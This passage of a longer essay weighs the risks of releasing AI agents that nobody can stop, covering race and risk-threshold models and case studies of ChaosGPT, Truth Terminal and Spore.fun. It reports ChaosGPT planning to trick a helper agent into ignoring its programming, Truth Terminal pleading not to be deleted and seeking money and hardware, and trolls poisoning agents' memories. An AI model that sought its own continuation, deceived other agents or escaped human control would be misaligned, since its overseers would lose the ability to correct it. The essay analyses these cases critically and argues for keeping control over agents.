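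A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't apply to all agents as such. It is right that an operator who allows for the curse can largely escape it, but this takes unusual modesty. The operator has to guess how many others could have released a similar agent and treat their restraint as evidence against doing it. An operator who is proud of being bolder than everyone else will instead see that restraint as a reason to go ahead.

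Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to take a step may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. For example, a researcher who finds autonomous agents too dangerous to build won't have one to release. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the step would affect, which for an uncontrollable AI could mean everyone alive.

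Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act alone, and notes that the 2016 paper concedes much of the historical case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. People whose contemporaries disapproved of them have also contributed a great deal to science. But a society has to survive a failed experiment to learn from it, and the historical record can't include a case in which someone acted alone and killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to record it.

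### "If I don't, someone worse will"

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project. He had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

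In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race of this kind between *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

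If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

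*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The model also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
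| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge. A team that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious, because the rival could take the lead by cutting its own safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. They also favour lines of research in which recklessness gains a team little time.

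The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can end up with an 80% chance of one. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because it has exactly one winner, no government, and no customers who might prefer a safer product.

Each of these teams could truthfully say that another would win if it dropped out. Whether this is a good reason to stay in depends on the odds. A careful operator's AI might have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a rival's AI a 20% chance. If the rival will certainly go ahead unless the careful operator goes first, going first halves the risk. If the rival has only a 40% chance of going ahead, staying out leaves a risk of 8%, and going first raises it to 10%. If going first doesn't stop the rival, both AIs are released and the risk is 28%. Rotblat's regrets were about estimates of this sort. It is easy to think badly of an opponent, and the rival may also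 believe that it is the careful one.

The argument is particularly weak as a defence of releasing an AI that nobody can stop. A company might win a race by testing less, but removing the off switch would rarely help it finish sooner. A hobbyist's agent doesn't prevent anyone else from releasing a worse one. Policing all other AIs would take an extremely powerful agent, and an operator who hoped for this would have to be right to trust it.

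### Betting a short life on a long one

A person might also gamble in order to avoid dying. Imagine a woman who expects to live for another 40 years. A superintelligence might cure ageing and let her live for 1,000, or it might kill her tomorrow. If every year counts equally, she should accept a risk of death *x* whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,000 > 40

which means any risk below 96%. But she may feel that a very long life would be only twice as good as the one she expects. In that case she needs (1 − *x*) × 2 to be greater than 1, and her cutoff is 50%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how she values the extra 960 years.

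Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to everyone now alive. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, people would live for roughly another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

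His general formula compares the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Impatience also lowers it. If someone values each year of life 3% less than the year before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years justifies a risk of only about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing one's life in the year 3000 nearly as much as one's life next year.

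Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. In his simplest timing model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay. This is a loss only if the launch would have worked, so when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the delay lowers each person's chance of survival by about two percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the gain in safety is at first slightly larger than this loss, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research achieves nothing, launching at once is best in the model even when the risk is 95%.

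Another version includes discounting, a better quality of life after the launch and some aversion to risk. In this version, if an AI starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 10% each year, its launch should be delayed by 8.4 years. The risk at launch would still be 20.6%.

The argument has reached people who build AI. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described it as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing for its health benefits even if there is a "non-zero chance" of it killing the species. That phrase understates the argument's cutoff, which is 97%. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves out future generations, whose existence would also be at stake.

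### What economists would risk for growth

The economist Charles Jones began with money instead of years. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. In his simple model, running it for *T* years multiplies everyone's consumption by *e*^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and leaves humanity alive with probability *e*^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. Society should keep the AI running until

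*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Growth of 10% divided by a risk of 1% is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money stops making them better off, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income brings the same benefit, for rich and poor alike. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, the benefit of extra money fades much faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance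 of extinction each year, the ratio is only 5 and they shouldn't run it at all.

Jones also considers a single gamble, taken once at the start. The highest acceptable risk is then

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

where *U* is the total welfare that people can expect over time. These are his cutoffs:

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
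|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Quickly (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Very quickly (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the two lower rows, even infinite wealth is hardly worth a gamble, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. Longer life is worth much more. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of losing the years they have.

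In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) asks beside the 33% figure, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" The guess is reasonable, but his model makes their behaviour more puzzling. It implies that poor people should be the most willing to gamble for growth, because they have the most to gain, and rich people the least willing. The founders of large AI companies are among the richest people alive. If they are gambling rationally, they probably want something other than more money, perhaps longer lives or the glory and influence that Bostrom lists.

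Jones's cutoffs are for a planner who cares about everyone equally, but a selfish operator has a much easier decision. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value an average life at around $10 million. A selfish operator could earn $1,000 from an agent that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At that value per life, the risk to the operator's own life is a cost of only $10, so running the agent looks worthwhile. The same risk to 340 million Americans is a cost of $3.4 billion. Jones told his audience that AI laboratories don't bear the cost of the risks they create for everyone else.

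Safety research can increase the danger when operators are selfish. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Someone willing to accept a risk of up to 50% would not launch an AI that had a 60% chance of killing everyone. If a new safety technique cut that chance to 40%, they would launch it, and everyone else would be worse off than before the technique existed.

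The same economics also supports spending a great deal on safety first. Jones estimates that the share of income worth spending, divided by the share left for consumption, equals the effectiveness of the spending times the size of the risk times the value of life. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk, and about 180 times a year's consumption for the value of a life, this ratio is 1.8%. In most of his fuller scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP on safety every year, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Anyone who cites Jones in support of a one-in-three gamble should also mention his case for safety spending.

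### The people who didn't agree

Bostrom's heart patient agrees to an operation that risks only one life, whereas launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including those who had refused.

A reader who commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that the analysis treats the surgery as something for a utilitarian planner to schedule, and that it leaves out much of what patients want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs is useful whoever ought to choose. His reply is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't justify an operator in using the paper's numbers as permission.

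Another commenter argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. This is partly unfair, because a life of 1,400 years justifies the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3%, and alchemists could not offer that. But the longer the promised life, the smaller the chance needed, and for a million years it would be one in 25,000. The welfare calculation for replacing humanity has the same weakness.

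Even perfectly selfish people would disagree about when to launch. If a year's delay would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, waiting would be worthwhile for a ten-year-old with 70 years left, for whom losing the year is as bad as about one extra percentage point of risk, but not for an 85-year-old with five years left, for whom it is as bad as about 16. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Operators who work out their own cutoff therefore learn very little about anyone else's.

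People who die during a delay never agreed to it either, and some of them would gladly have taken the gamble of a launch. This is a serious objection to waiting, and it counts against treating a permanent ban as the safe default. But a delay leaves most people alive to change their minds, while a failed launch would leave nobody. The people who die waiting would die of ageing, whereas the launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

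Societies allow people to impose some risks on others without asking each of them. Every driver endangers pedestrians, but the danger from one driver is tiny, most pedestrians benefit from roads, and voters have some influence over the speed limit. A person who secretly starts an AI with a serious chance of killing everyone can't justify the risk in any of these ways.

Jones points out that in his model, a certainty that 10% of people will die is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone will, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people think extinction is worse, because no one would survive to inherit what the dead left behind. If they are right, the acceptable risk is lower than the figures in his table, even for a planner with everyone's permission.

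### What AI leaders say about the odds

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that AI could turn out very badly, and some have put odds on it. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw about an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of annihilation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event that September that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a number in July 2025, he declined because he thought it would suggest false precision, but said the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible.

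These answers are hard to compare. Musk was talking about annihilation, while a future could go "really, really badly" and still leave most people alive. They are also estimates of the risk from AI as a whole, not of what one company adds to it. Amodei could believe that the risk is 25% and that it would be 30% without Anthropic. For comparison, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

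The leaders' reasons for continuing are similar to the arguments above. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. He also has a personal reason to care about delay. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that his father had died of an illness for which a much better treatment arrived a few years later. His father's death illustrates the harm from delay in Bostrom's surgery analogy, but it supports faster medicine more directly than a gamble with everyone's life.

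Google's Sundar Pichai gave Fridman a different reason for optimism in June 2025. He thought the underlying risk was fairly high, but expected humanity to unite against the danger as it became more obvious. This could work if the danger grows slowly and visibly, but it would fail if an AI hid its intentions or if the companies in the race each waited for the others to stop.

Musk has been the most open about his own feelings. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Bostrom's and Jones's formulas don't include this curiosity, but it may explain better than they do why some people accept the risk.

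A few remarks on podcasts and stages are weak evidence of what the speakers believe, because people round their numbers and a company can benefit from describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. The curse also affects who gets asked, since someone who thought the risk unacceptable would be less likely to be running an AI company. According to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones has been watching developers and investors such as OpenAI's Sam Altman struggle with this dilemma. He thinks they acknowledge that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

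### Developing AI and releasing it are different gambles

Continuing to develop AI despite a 25% risk is different from deciding to release a system that resists being stopped, because developers can still test what they have built, repair it, or leave it switched off. Bostrom's advice depends on this difference. He recommends moving quickly until AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) is ready, then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, because researchers will have the real system to study.

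He also models safety tests, and finds it best to let the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario, with AGI five years away, testing extends the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing is useful only if someone can act on a bad result, and an operator who has given up the ability to stop an agent can't do that, even if they keep learning about it.

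An operator who has watched an agent resist shutdown has evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose one agent in ten is dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous agents and 10% of harmless ones resist shutdown in a trial. After seeing an agent resist, the operator should raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 47%. Releasing that agent is riskier than releasing an untested one, even though the operator knows more about it.

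The benefits also differ. The gamble for a longer life succeeds only if the AI helps to cure diseases and people receive the cures. Hugh's map-selling agent won't extend anybody's life.

Some cases fall in between, such as a model that sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. A company that sells access to the model can still withdraw that access. If the company publishes the weights, it can't get them back, although each person who runs a copy can still switch that copy off.

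The risk from a single agent may also be very small. Hugh could reasonably think that a program for selling maps has no chance of ending the world, so he wouldn't need a theory of how much extinction risk is acceptable. He and everyone else who releases an agent would only need to be right about what their agent can do.

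## Agents released as jokes, art and experiments, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and posted a video of its progress. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model split a goal into tasks, search the web, keep notes in files and start other agents to help. ChaosGPT failed, as the user presumably expected.

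The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* lists ChaosGPT's other goals as world domination, spreading chaos and destruction, manipulating humanity, and immortality. The user chose "continuous mode", in which Auto-GPT runs until it reaches its goals. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the program displayed a warning to continue "at your own risk" and a final yes-or-no prompt, and the user typed "y".

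Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about a Soviet nuclear bomb, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers with similar interests. It started a second agent, based on the older GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on weapons. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT drew up a plan to trick it into ignoring its programming, and when this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Its only effect on the world by the time Vice published the article was two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

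ChaosGPT's goal of immortality makes it an early example of an agent whose operator told it to preserve itself. But it had no money and no other machine to run on. The operator could stop it by closing the program, and OpenAI could do so by cancelling the account it used.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls such demonstrations "impotent", but suggests that a more capable agent told to "survive and spread" could use the methods of North Korea, whose hacking and cryptocurrency theft have brought in billions. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will give an agent such an instruction, if only for fun, though it is no evidence that an agent could use those methods. The joke is safe only while the model is weak, and someone who repeats it with every new model may come to expect that nothing will happen.

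### A bot that asked for money

Truth Terminal lasted longer than ChaosGPT and became rich, with a great deal of human help. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to the journalist Burt Helm. In early 2024 Ayrey began long conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, nudging it towards subjects such as consciousness. He then set two copies of the model talking to each other endlessly and published their conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the copies invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet.

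The online magazine Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal began with a mistake. Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude in his place, so he trained Llama 70B, a model with publicly available weights, on his own conversations. Because of an error in his code, the training put far too much emphasis on messages of his that had made Claude refuse. The resulting model talked like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. It also wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and wanted to get onto other computers. In mid-2024 Ayrey gave it an account on X, formerly Twitter, so that it could make its case to the public.

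These pleas are poor evidence of a drive like the chess robot's, but they can still affect people, and an agent that can't copy itself may last a long time if somebody grows fond of it. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey recalls the bot telling him it felt sad when he turned it off, and says its humour persuaded him to act on its behalf. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicted in 2023 that people would form emotional bonds with chatbots and that some would demand autonomy for them.

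Marc Andreessen, the investor who listed e/acc thinkers among his patron saints, soon followed the account and offered to fund it. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it became less able to earn money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. He seemed amused, so the gift is weak evidence that he wanted an AI to become independent. But the bot had asked for hardware, upgrades and savings, which a self-preserving AI would need.

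The philosopher Seth Lazar explains in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) how the bot became a millionaire that October. An unidentified person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, inspired by the invented religion, and another user offered to send some to the bot. It replied with its wallet address. Automated accounts that look for popular jokes and sell coins based on them helped spread the news. When the price reached $0.52, the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million. The price later peaked at $0.85, making all the tokens together worth almost $900 million. The bot owned only about 0.2% of them, and nearly all the money belonged to people.

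### How much Ayrey still approved

Buyers cared whether a human was writing the posts. The price once plunged because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that Truth Terminal wasn't an AI.

The bot could do very little alone. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts, chose which messages it replied to, and carried out its transactions after consulting it. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, but it couldn't send any without Ayrey's agreement. In the CIP interview, Ayrey says he chose between alternative outputs and followed the ones that seemed most novel. His editing therefore partly shaped the character the public knew.

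Academic papers have made Truth Terminal sound more independent than it was. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls it an autonomous chatbot that independently manages its own account and wallet, and *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) even credits it with issuing GOAT. If researchers who specialise in such agents can overestimate their autonomy, investors and journalists probably do so too.

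The bot's money also made it a target. According to Pirate Wires, someone in Australia hacked Ayrey, swindled buyers and gambled the money away in online casinos. The bot once promoted a token after another account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. The threat worked on a model that had learned to write as if it feared deletion. Building an agent to value its survival gives other people a way to coerce it with threats.

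Ayrey responded by adding human control. He built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency promoters, and in January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians. He hopes the bot will eventually choose to become an investor and sit on his board. This arrangement could lead to a release if the custodians stepped aside, but so far people have had to approve what the bot does.

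He thinks such projects could make AI safer. He expects people to train AI however they like, whatever the large companies do, and wants to create enough friendly AIs that no single bad actor can ruin everything. He also wants to fill the internet with hopeful stories for future models to learn from. But his own bot became famous for a crude character that came from a coding error, which suggests that competition for attention may favour shocking AIs over friendly ones, much as Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish agents. Friendly AIs would also protect people only if they could stop a dangerous one.

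Lazar defends projects like Truth Terminal as a kind of inoculation, because people can learn from small upheavals which parts of the economy need protection before the stakes get higher. This is a fair defence of Truth Terminal, whose creator could silence it whenever he liked. It is less convincing for agents that are hard to stop, because their operators may not be able to keep the upheavals small.

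### Replacing the creator's word with sealed hardware

People who bought GOAT had to take Ayrey's word for how much of the bot's behaviour was its own. Other developers tried to make such trust unnecessary by running agents in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip. An agent can keep its keys secret from its developer there, and the machine's owner can't read or change anything inside. The chip can issue a certificate with a fingerprint of the program it is running. Anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the published code, and if the two match, nobody has tampered with the program.

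The certificate shows which program is running, but not whether its decisions are sensible. The language model can still produce false information or be tricked. A sealed chip also doesn't stop the machine's owner from unplugging it, so developers often combine sealed chips with networks of independent hosts who accept cryptocurrency from anyone, which lets an agent move to another machine.

The artistic experiment *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* was the first to run an agent built with ElizaOS, a free toolkit, entirely inside such a seal. Thousands of agents followed, many of them far less independent. Hu and colleagues report that tokens connected with these agents had a total market value of $10 billion by December 2024. That figure multiplies the latest price by the number of tokens, but holders could never have sold them all at that price.

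### Spore.fun: earn, reproduce or shut down

Spore.fun came closer to a deliberate release because its developers designed its agents to fund themselves and reproduce without human direction. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which provides sealed computing, launched it on 25 December 2024. They described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents" and set a rule that only AI may create AI.

The project also had a scientific purpose. Artificial life researchers want to reproduce open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of organism keep appearing, as they have in nature. Earlier simulations called Tierra and Avida produced digital organisms that evolved new survival strategies, including parasitism. But after a while nothing new appeared, because the organisms had adapted to everything in their small, fixed worlds. Some researchers concluded that open-ended evolution needs an environment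 that keeps changing. The scientific case for Spore.fun therefore depends on releasing the agents onto the internet, which keeps changing in ways that a safe laboratory copy would not.

Each Spore.fun agent first issues its own token and promotes it on X. It uses the money it raises to pay Phala for computing. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. A routine in its code then copies its settings, randomly changes some of them, such as how often the agent posts, and starts a child agent with its own wallet and token. An agent that doesn't reach the threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, shuts itself down, and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

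This is simpler than the self-replication that safety researchers test for. The developers had already written the copying routine and Phala's servers were available, so the agents didn't have to break into a computer or work out how to copy themselves.

Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, all but 946 of them replies. They also analysed the agents' transactions, which are public on the blockchain, and interviewed the developers twice, for an hour each time.

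Only AI was supposed to create AI in this project, and the basic design worked. The original agent, which humans had created, had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next generation had six agents, the one after that had four, and the last had one. The average number of children per agent went from two to three, then fell to about 0.67 and 0.25, and a population shrinks if that number stays below one. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

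### What the designers didn't expect

Traders known as snipers used automated programs to watch the wallets that paid for new launches. Whenever a parent agent tried to launch a child's token, the snipers immediately bought the initial supply, which left ordinary buyers with nothing and the new agent without the money it needed. The earliest launches failed this way. The developers then spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that attracted the fewest snipers, but legitimate buyers complained. The third version launched candidates at random, dropped any that looked suspicious, and published a token's address only once its buyers seemed genuine.

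Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey. The comparison is only half right, because the snipers adapted while people wrote each new defence and gave it to the agents. Hu and Rong recognise that this makes the experiment less pure, and ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild.

The agents' memory also left them open to manipulation. Each agent stored every reply it received and drew on these when writing new posts, so trolls could make it repeat an insult by sending the insult often enough. A developer described a similar attack in which people spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it acted as if it owned that token. For an agent that controls money, this is as serious as a stolen password, and it can happen even when the sealed chip works perfectly.

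Adam and Eve ran on identical code but soon responded differently to a developer's proposal to give their children "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong turned these responses into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would compete with no protection against snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and keep fixed reserves.

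Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories and say that it doesn't show intent. Even that explanation goes beyond the evidence, because language models choose their words partly at random, and two copies with the same memories might also have disagreed. Testing it would require asking copies with each set of memories the same question many times. The difference also lasted because Tong wrote it into the rules.

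Spore.fun's agents were much less independent than advertised. The developers kept a kill switch that could end any of them, and one developer said it stopped an agent automatically if its market value fell for two weeks. X limited how often accounts could post, required a phone number from those that used its developer tools, and could suspend any bot it considered manipulative. An agent that depends on attention can't survive long without an audience, even if a chip protects its keys.

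The study covers only five generations, which never produced open-ended evolution, so it can't show what such agents would do over a longer period. It also relies partly on the developers' own data and explanations. But it shows that a small team could release agents that handled real money and produced offspring. Some people who traded the agents' tokens made money and others presumably lost it. Hu and Rong ask who is responsible for the losses, especially when the agent is another agent's grandchild. They also ask whether anyone should do this kind of research at all, since more capable agents would make the same experiment more dangerous.

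### Thirteen people who build agents without owners

Hu and Rong also worked with Yuhan Liu to find out why people build agents that nobody controls. They interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and then asking interviewees to suggest others. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain. The speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS.

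Trust was the main motive. Some interviewees trusted machines more than people, and one said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that buyers feel safer when an agent holds the keys to a wallet, because no human can suddenly sell everything in it. A third emphasised sealed chips, which let depositors check that nobody has built a back door into the agent that manages their money.

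The claim that AIs don't trick people is false. ChaosGPT planned to trick its helper, and Hu and colleagues include deception among the known faults of language models. The point about wallets is better but narrow, because an agent's control of its own wallet doesn't stop the developer from selling tokens held elsewhere. Ayrey had 1.25 million GOAT of his own.

Interviewees also expected practical benefits. An agent can carry out a policy at any hour without a person on hand, and keeps doing so after the people who wrote the policy have left. If it makes its payments on a blockchain, anyone can check them against what the community voted for. Speakers at the summit imagined agents that moderate discussions, distribute grants or explain complicated financial products to beginners. The founders of the DeepGov project proposed AI "politicians" with published values, whose decisions anyone could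 rerun.

Most of these uses don't require an agent that nobody can stop. DeepGov's founders want people to keep control of funding decisions, and Buterin described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. An interviewee from an investment company came closest to the opposite view, predicting agents that improve themselves over decentralised networks without human intervention. But unlike Sutton or Faggella, no interviewee wanted AI to replace humanity, as far as the study reports.

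### Distrust of central control

Some interviewees preferred decentralised agents because they distrusted any system that a few people control. An ordinary agent depends on its owner, who can secretly change its instructions, and on an AI company, which can close the owner's account or withdraw the model. Someone who has lost savings to a dishonest fund manager may reasonably want a manager that no one can bribe.

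But locking humans out to guard against dishonesty also stops them from correcting the agent's mistakes. Imagine a savings club whose treasurer has a 2% chance each year of running off with the money. The club hires an agent that has a 10% chance each year of making a ruinous mistake, and the treasurer would catch nine out of ten of these. If the treasurer can overrule the agent, the club has about a 3% chance each year of losing everything. If the club seals the agent so that nobody can overrule it, the chance is 10%. Sealing the agent is safer only if its chance of making a ruinous mistake is below about 2.2% a year.

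The club could also split the power to override the agent among five members and require any three to agree. If each member has an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 13,000. The true risk would be higher, since friends may be dishonest together, but the club would be protected against a single thief and could still stop the agent. Interviewees knew about such arrangements, and one suggested that a group of key-holders could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. Distrust of central control therefore supports dividing control much more strongly than it supports abolishing it.

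Hu and colleagues call the underlying dilemma a paradox. Builders put an agent where nobody can interfere with it because they don't trust people, but the language model inside isn't reliable either. Adding a kill switch gives central control back to whoever holds it, but without one nobody can stop an agent that goes wrong.

The interviewees admitted much of this. One compared giving such agents power to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down and won't restart somewhere else. A third had built an app where agents published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Several pointed out that agents can't learn from punishment, since they have no body to feel pain and can't be held responsible.

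It is unclear who should be responsible instead. One developer believed that his team was legally responsible for an agent because they kept it running, even though someone else had launched the token. If whoever controls an agent is liable for it, a developer has a selfish reason to give up control.

Builders wanted their agents to be independent, but few achieved this, and most agents were easier to stop than the theory suggests. One interviewee said the models and the logic connecting them usually run on ordinary company servers. Another said most agents would fail without outside data and models, but that one running entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network.

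### What the projects rewarded

None of these builders said that they released an agent to get rich, but money and attention shaped what they made. Spore.fun is the clearest case. Its stated aim was to study evolution, but its only measure of an agent's fitness was the market value of a token. Whether an agent died or reproduced therefore depended on how much it excited speculators, regardless of whether it did anything useful. The developers may have been sincerely interested in artificial life, but Phala also stood to gain from the experiment's success, since every surviving agent paid it rent.

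Ayrey's motives are less clear. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes him saying he is "not a crypto person at all", and he seemed surprised by what happened. Yet according to Lazar, he had hinted in August 2024 at launching a coin, and his GOAT holdings were worth more than $800,000 by late October. Lazar thought he was motivated by delight in the absurdity and by the attention to his research. Ayrey later decided to filter out cryptocurrency promoters, which supports Lazar's view, because someone who mainly wanted money would have had little reason to do so.

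Interviewees themselves noticed the pull of money. One said that crypto enthusiasts treat what they put into an agent as game tokens and don't much mind losing it. Another warned that "the horror of crypto is that everything becomes a market". Hu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent tells a good story, the story attracts money, and the money attracts more people to hear the next story. Agents that compete this way learn to be entertaining, or their developers learn to make them so.

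Tokens also make agents harder to switch off. If an operator stops an agent, its token will probably become worthless, so everyone who holds the token has a reason to object. Some might pay to keep the agent running after its creator has lost interest, to protect their money. An agent with thousands of investors may therefore not need to cover its own running costs, unlike a self-funding agent such as Automaton, released in 2026.

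ChaosGPT offered its user no money, only an audience. That was enough to produce the most openly hostile instructions of the three projects.
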